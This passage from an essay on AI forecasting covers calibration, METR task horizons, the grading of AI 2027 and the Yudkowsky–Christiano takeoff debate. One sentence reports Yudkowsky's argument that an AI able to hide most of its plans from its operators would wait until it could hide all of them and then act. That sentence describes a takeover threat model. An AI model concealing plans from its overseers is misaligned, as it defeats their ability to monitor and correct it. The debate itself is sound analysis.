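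A large revision isn't proof of a mistake either. Greenblatt lowered his probability of fully automated AI research by the start of 2029 from 25% to 15% after GPT-5. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reports that he later raised it to just under 30%. If a well-calibrated forecaster starts at probability $p$, the squares of their changes add up to $p(1-p)$ on average by the time the question resolves. Starting from 25%, the average total is about 0.19, and the squares of Greenblatt's two changes add up to about 0.03.

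Repeated revisions in one direction are suspicious, because a forecaster who expects to raise an estimate next month should raise it now. According to Sarma and colleagues, estimates of when AI would reach thresholds like those on Metaculus, a forecasting site, went from about 50 years away to about five. Part of that shift must be a response to real surprises, but its size and consistent direction suggest that forecasters were slow to update on the evidence. The shift doesn't show that the latest median is right, because none of those questions has resolved.

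### Judgement against the trend

The Forecasting Research Institute's experts also gave even odds that AI would reach an 80% horizon of 8 hours by 2030. Combined with their forecast of 3.4 hours for the end of 2026, this implies that the doubling time will suddenly lengthen from 7 months to between two and a half and three years. The two medians may come from different people, so perhaps no single expert holds both views. The superforecasters' median date for reaching 8 hours was 2028. But METR's November results suggest that models may already have reached 8 hours.

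In Epoch AI's review, forecasters did well where they stayed close to the trend. On FrontierMath, their median forecast was 40% and the best score was 40.7%. They did worst on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, where they predicted 62% and the result was 82%. Some had argued that the tasks were hard, without extrapolating past scores, and others that companies would be reluctant to report high scores. On SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, they predicted 88% and the result was 80.9%. Most of the forecasters already expected rapid progress, and half thought machines would outperform humans at every task by 2030. Those who gave later dates did about as well on the benchmarks.

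Departures in the other direction have failed too. *2025 in AI predictions* lists Elon Musk's forecast that AI would probably be smarter than any single human within a year, and judges it mostly false. It also lists a forecast that gave a 60% chance of an OpenAI reasoning model solving one of mathematics' million-dollar Millennium problems in 2025. That didn't happen, though one miss at 60% is weak evidence about the forecaster. In March 2025, Anthropic forecast systems that match Nobel prize winners in most disciplines by late 2026 or early 2027, as quoted in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, so little time is left for that forecast to come true.

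AI 2027 is harder to grade because it is a story with many separate predictions. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote it, says in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that they wanted it to be as plausible as such a detailed story could be, and that its overall timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. Lifland's median for a superhuman coder was 2030, later than the December 2028 their model gave, because he allowed for mistakes in the model. He now thinks 2030 looks more accurate.

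AI 2027 came out in April 2025 and has AI taking over coding at the start of 2027, 21 months later. When the group graded its 2025 predictions, it estimated that reality had moved at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that pace, the 21 months become 32, which puts the date at the end of 2027. The 65% is an average over categories of prediction, but the median over individual predictions was 84%, which gives May 2027. The group prefers the lower figure because 7 of the 15 individual predictions were about compute.

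An error on a chart affected the grade even more. METR's 80% horizon was moving at 1.04 times the predicted pace when measured against a central trajectory from the original model, but at 0.66 times when measured against the erroneous line the group had published.

By August 2026 the overall estimate had risen to between 70% and 90%. The group had also dropped some old predictions and changed how it graded others, so the rise doesn't show that AI sped up by the same amount. The August forecasts are conditional on AI developing as fast as is technically feasible, so a deliberate slowdown would make them impossible to score.

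### Departing from a trend on theoretical grounds

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, have had the most extensive argument about whether theory should override trends. They were debating takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* recounts a similar debate between Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson in 2008.

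In his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano argued that before anyone builds an incredibly powerful AI, someone will build a slightly worse one, which will already have transformed the world. He therefore expected world output to double over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. If he is right, warning signs will appear in economic data well before the takeoff ends.

In Yudkowsky and Christiano's (2021) discussion of the essay, Yudkowsky accepted that there is always a precursor but denied that its effect has to be proportionate. An hour before the first nuclear reactor went critical, it was almost critical but of no use as a source of power. He argued that an AI that can hide 95% of its plans from its operators will wait, but may act once it can hide all of them. He expected economic growth to stay on trend until AI abruptly ends it.

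Christiano and Yudkowsky also disagreed about why humans affect the world so much more than chimpanzees do, despite having similar brains. Christiano argued that evolution wasn't selecting for usefulness in the modern sense, whereas AI developers are, and that progress tends to be smooth in whatever people are trying to improve. Yudkowsky replied that this explains why AI might differ from evolution, but not why its progress would be smooth. He thinks human evolution shows that a small change in design can produce abilities across many fields at once.

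Christiano's argument is a good reason to trust trendlines for measures that developers work hard to improve, such as scores on software tasks, but a weaker one for abilities nobody is training directly. Yudkowsky's examples show that smooth progress in technology doesn't guarantee smooth effects, but they aren't enough to estimate how likely an abrupt change is or when it would come.

Christiano and Yudkowsky found it hard to agree on a bet because their near-term forecasts were so similar. They settled on whether an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022) gives his probability as 8% and Yudkowsky's as 16%. Google and OpenAI both announced gold-medal scores in 2025, and according to a comment under the post, Christiano confirmed that he had lost.

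Yudkowsky had given an AI winning gold twice the probability that Christiano had, so someone who had trusted both equally should now give Yudkowsky twice Christiano's weight, or 67% of the total. If no AI had won gold, the ratio would have been 0.92 to 0.84 in Christiano's favor, giving him only about a tenth more weight than Yudkowsky.

Christiano warned against reading too much into either result. Neither of them had thought about the question for long, and the bet didn't test trend extrapolation because there was hardly any trend to use. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) adds that the five problems the AI systems solved were no harder than ones AI could already do, while the sixth was far beyond anything AI had solved. Christiano might have won if the problems had been slightly different.

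Most current disagreements are about whether doubling times will keep shrinking as horizons lengthen, a milder possibility than an abrupt takeoff. Cotra gives one reason they might. Nobody can usefully split an hour of debugging among several people, but a month-long project divides fairly well into shorter tasks. AI systems that can reliably do 80-hour tasks might therefore manage projects of any length by dividing them up. She thinks this probably won't fully work, because dividing up a six-month project might itself take two months and require understanding the whole project.

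Greenblatt quantified this disagreement in 2025. On his 170-day trend, AI would reach one-month tasks at 80% reliability in four years. He gave a 10% to 15% chance that doubling times would shrink enough to cut this to two years, and estimated that Kokotajlo would give a 35% chance. Greenblatt's main reasons for his lower probability were that a plain exponential still fitted the data well and that the skills people need keep changing as tasks get longer, up to tasks of several months.

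New scores can gradually settle that question, because the two views predict different doubling times. They can't test Yudkowsky's view before the break, because until then it predicts the same scores as the trendline. A forecaster has to judge from the arguments alone how likely such a break is, and then allow for it in the published range. If they put the chance at 5%, a range that covers 80% of outcomes on the trend covers only 76% overall.
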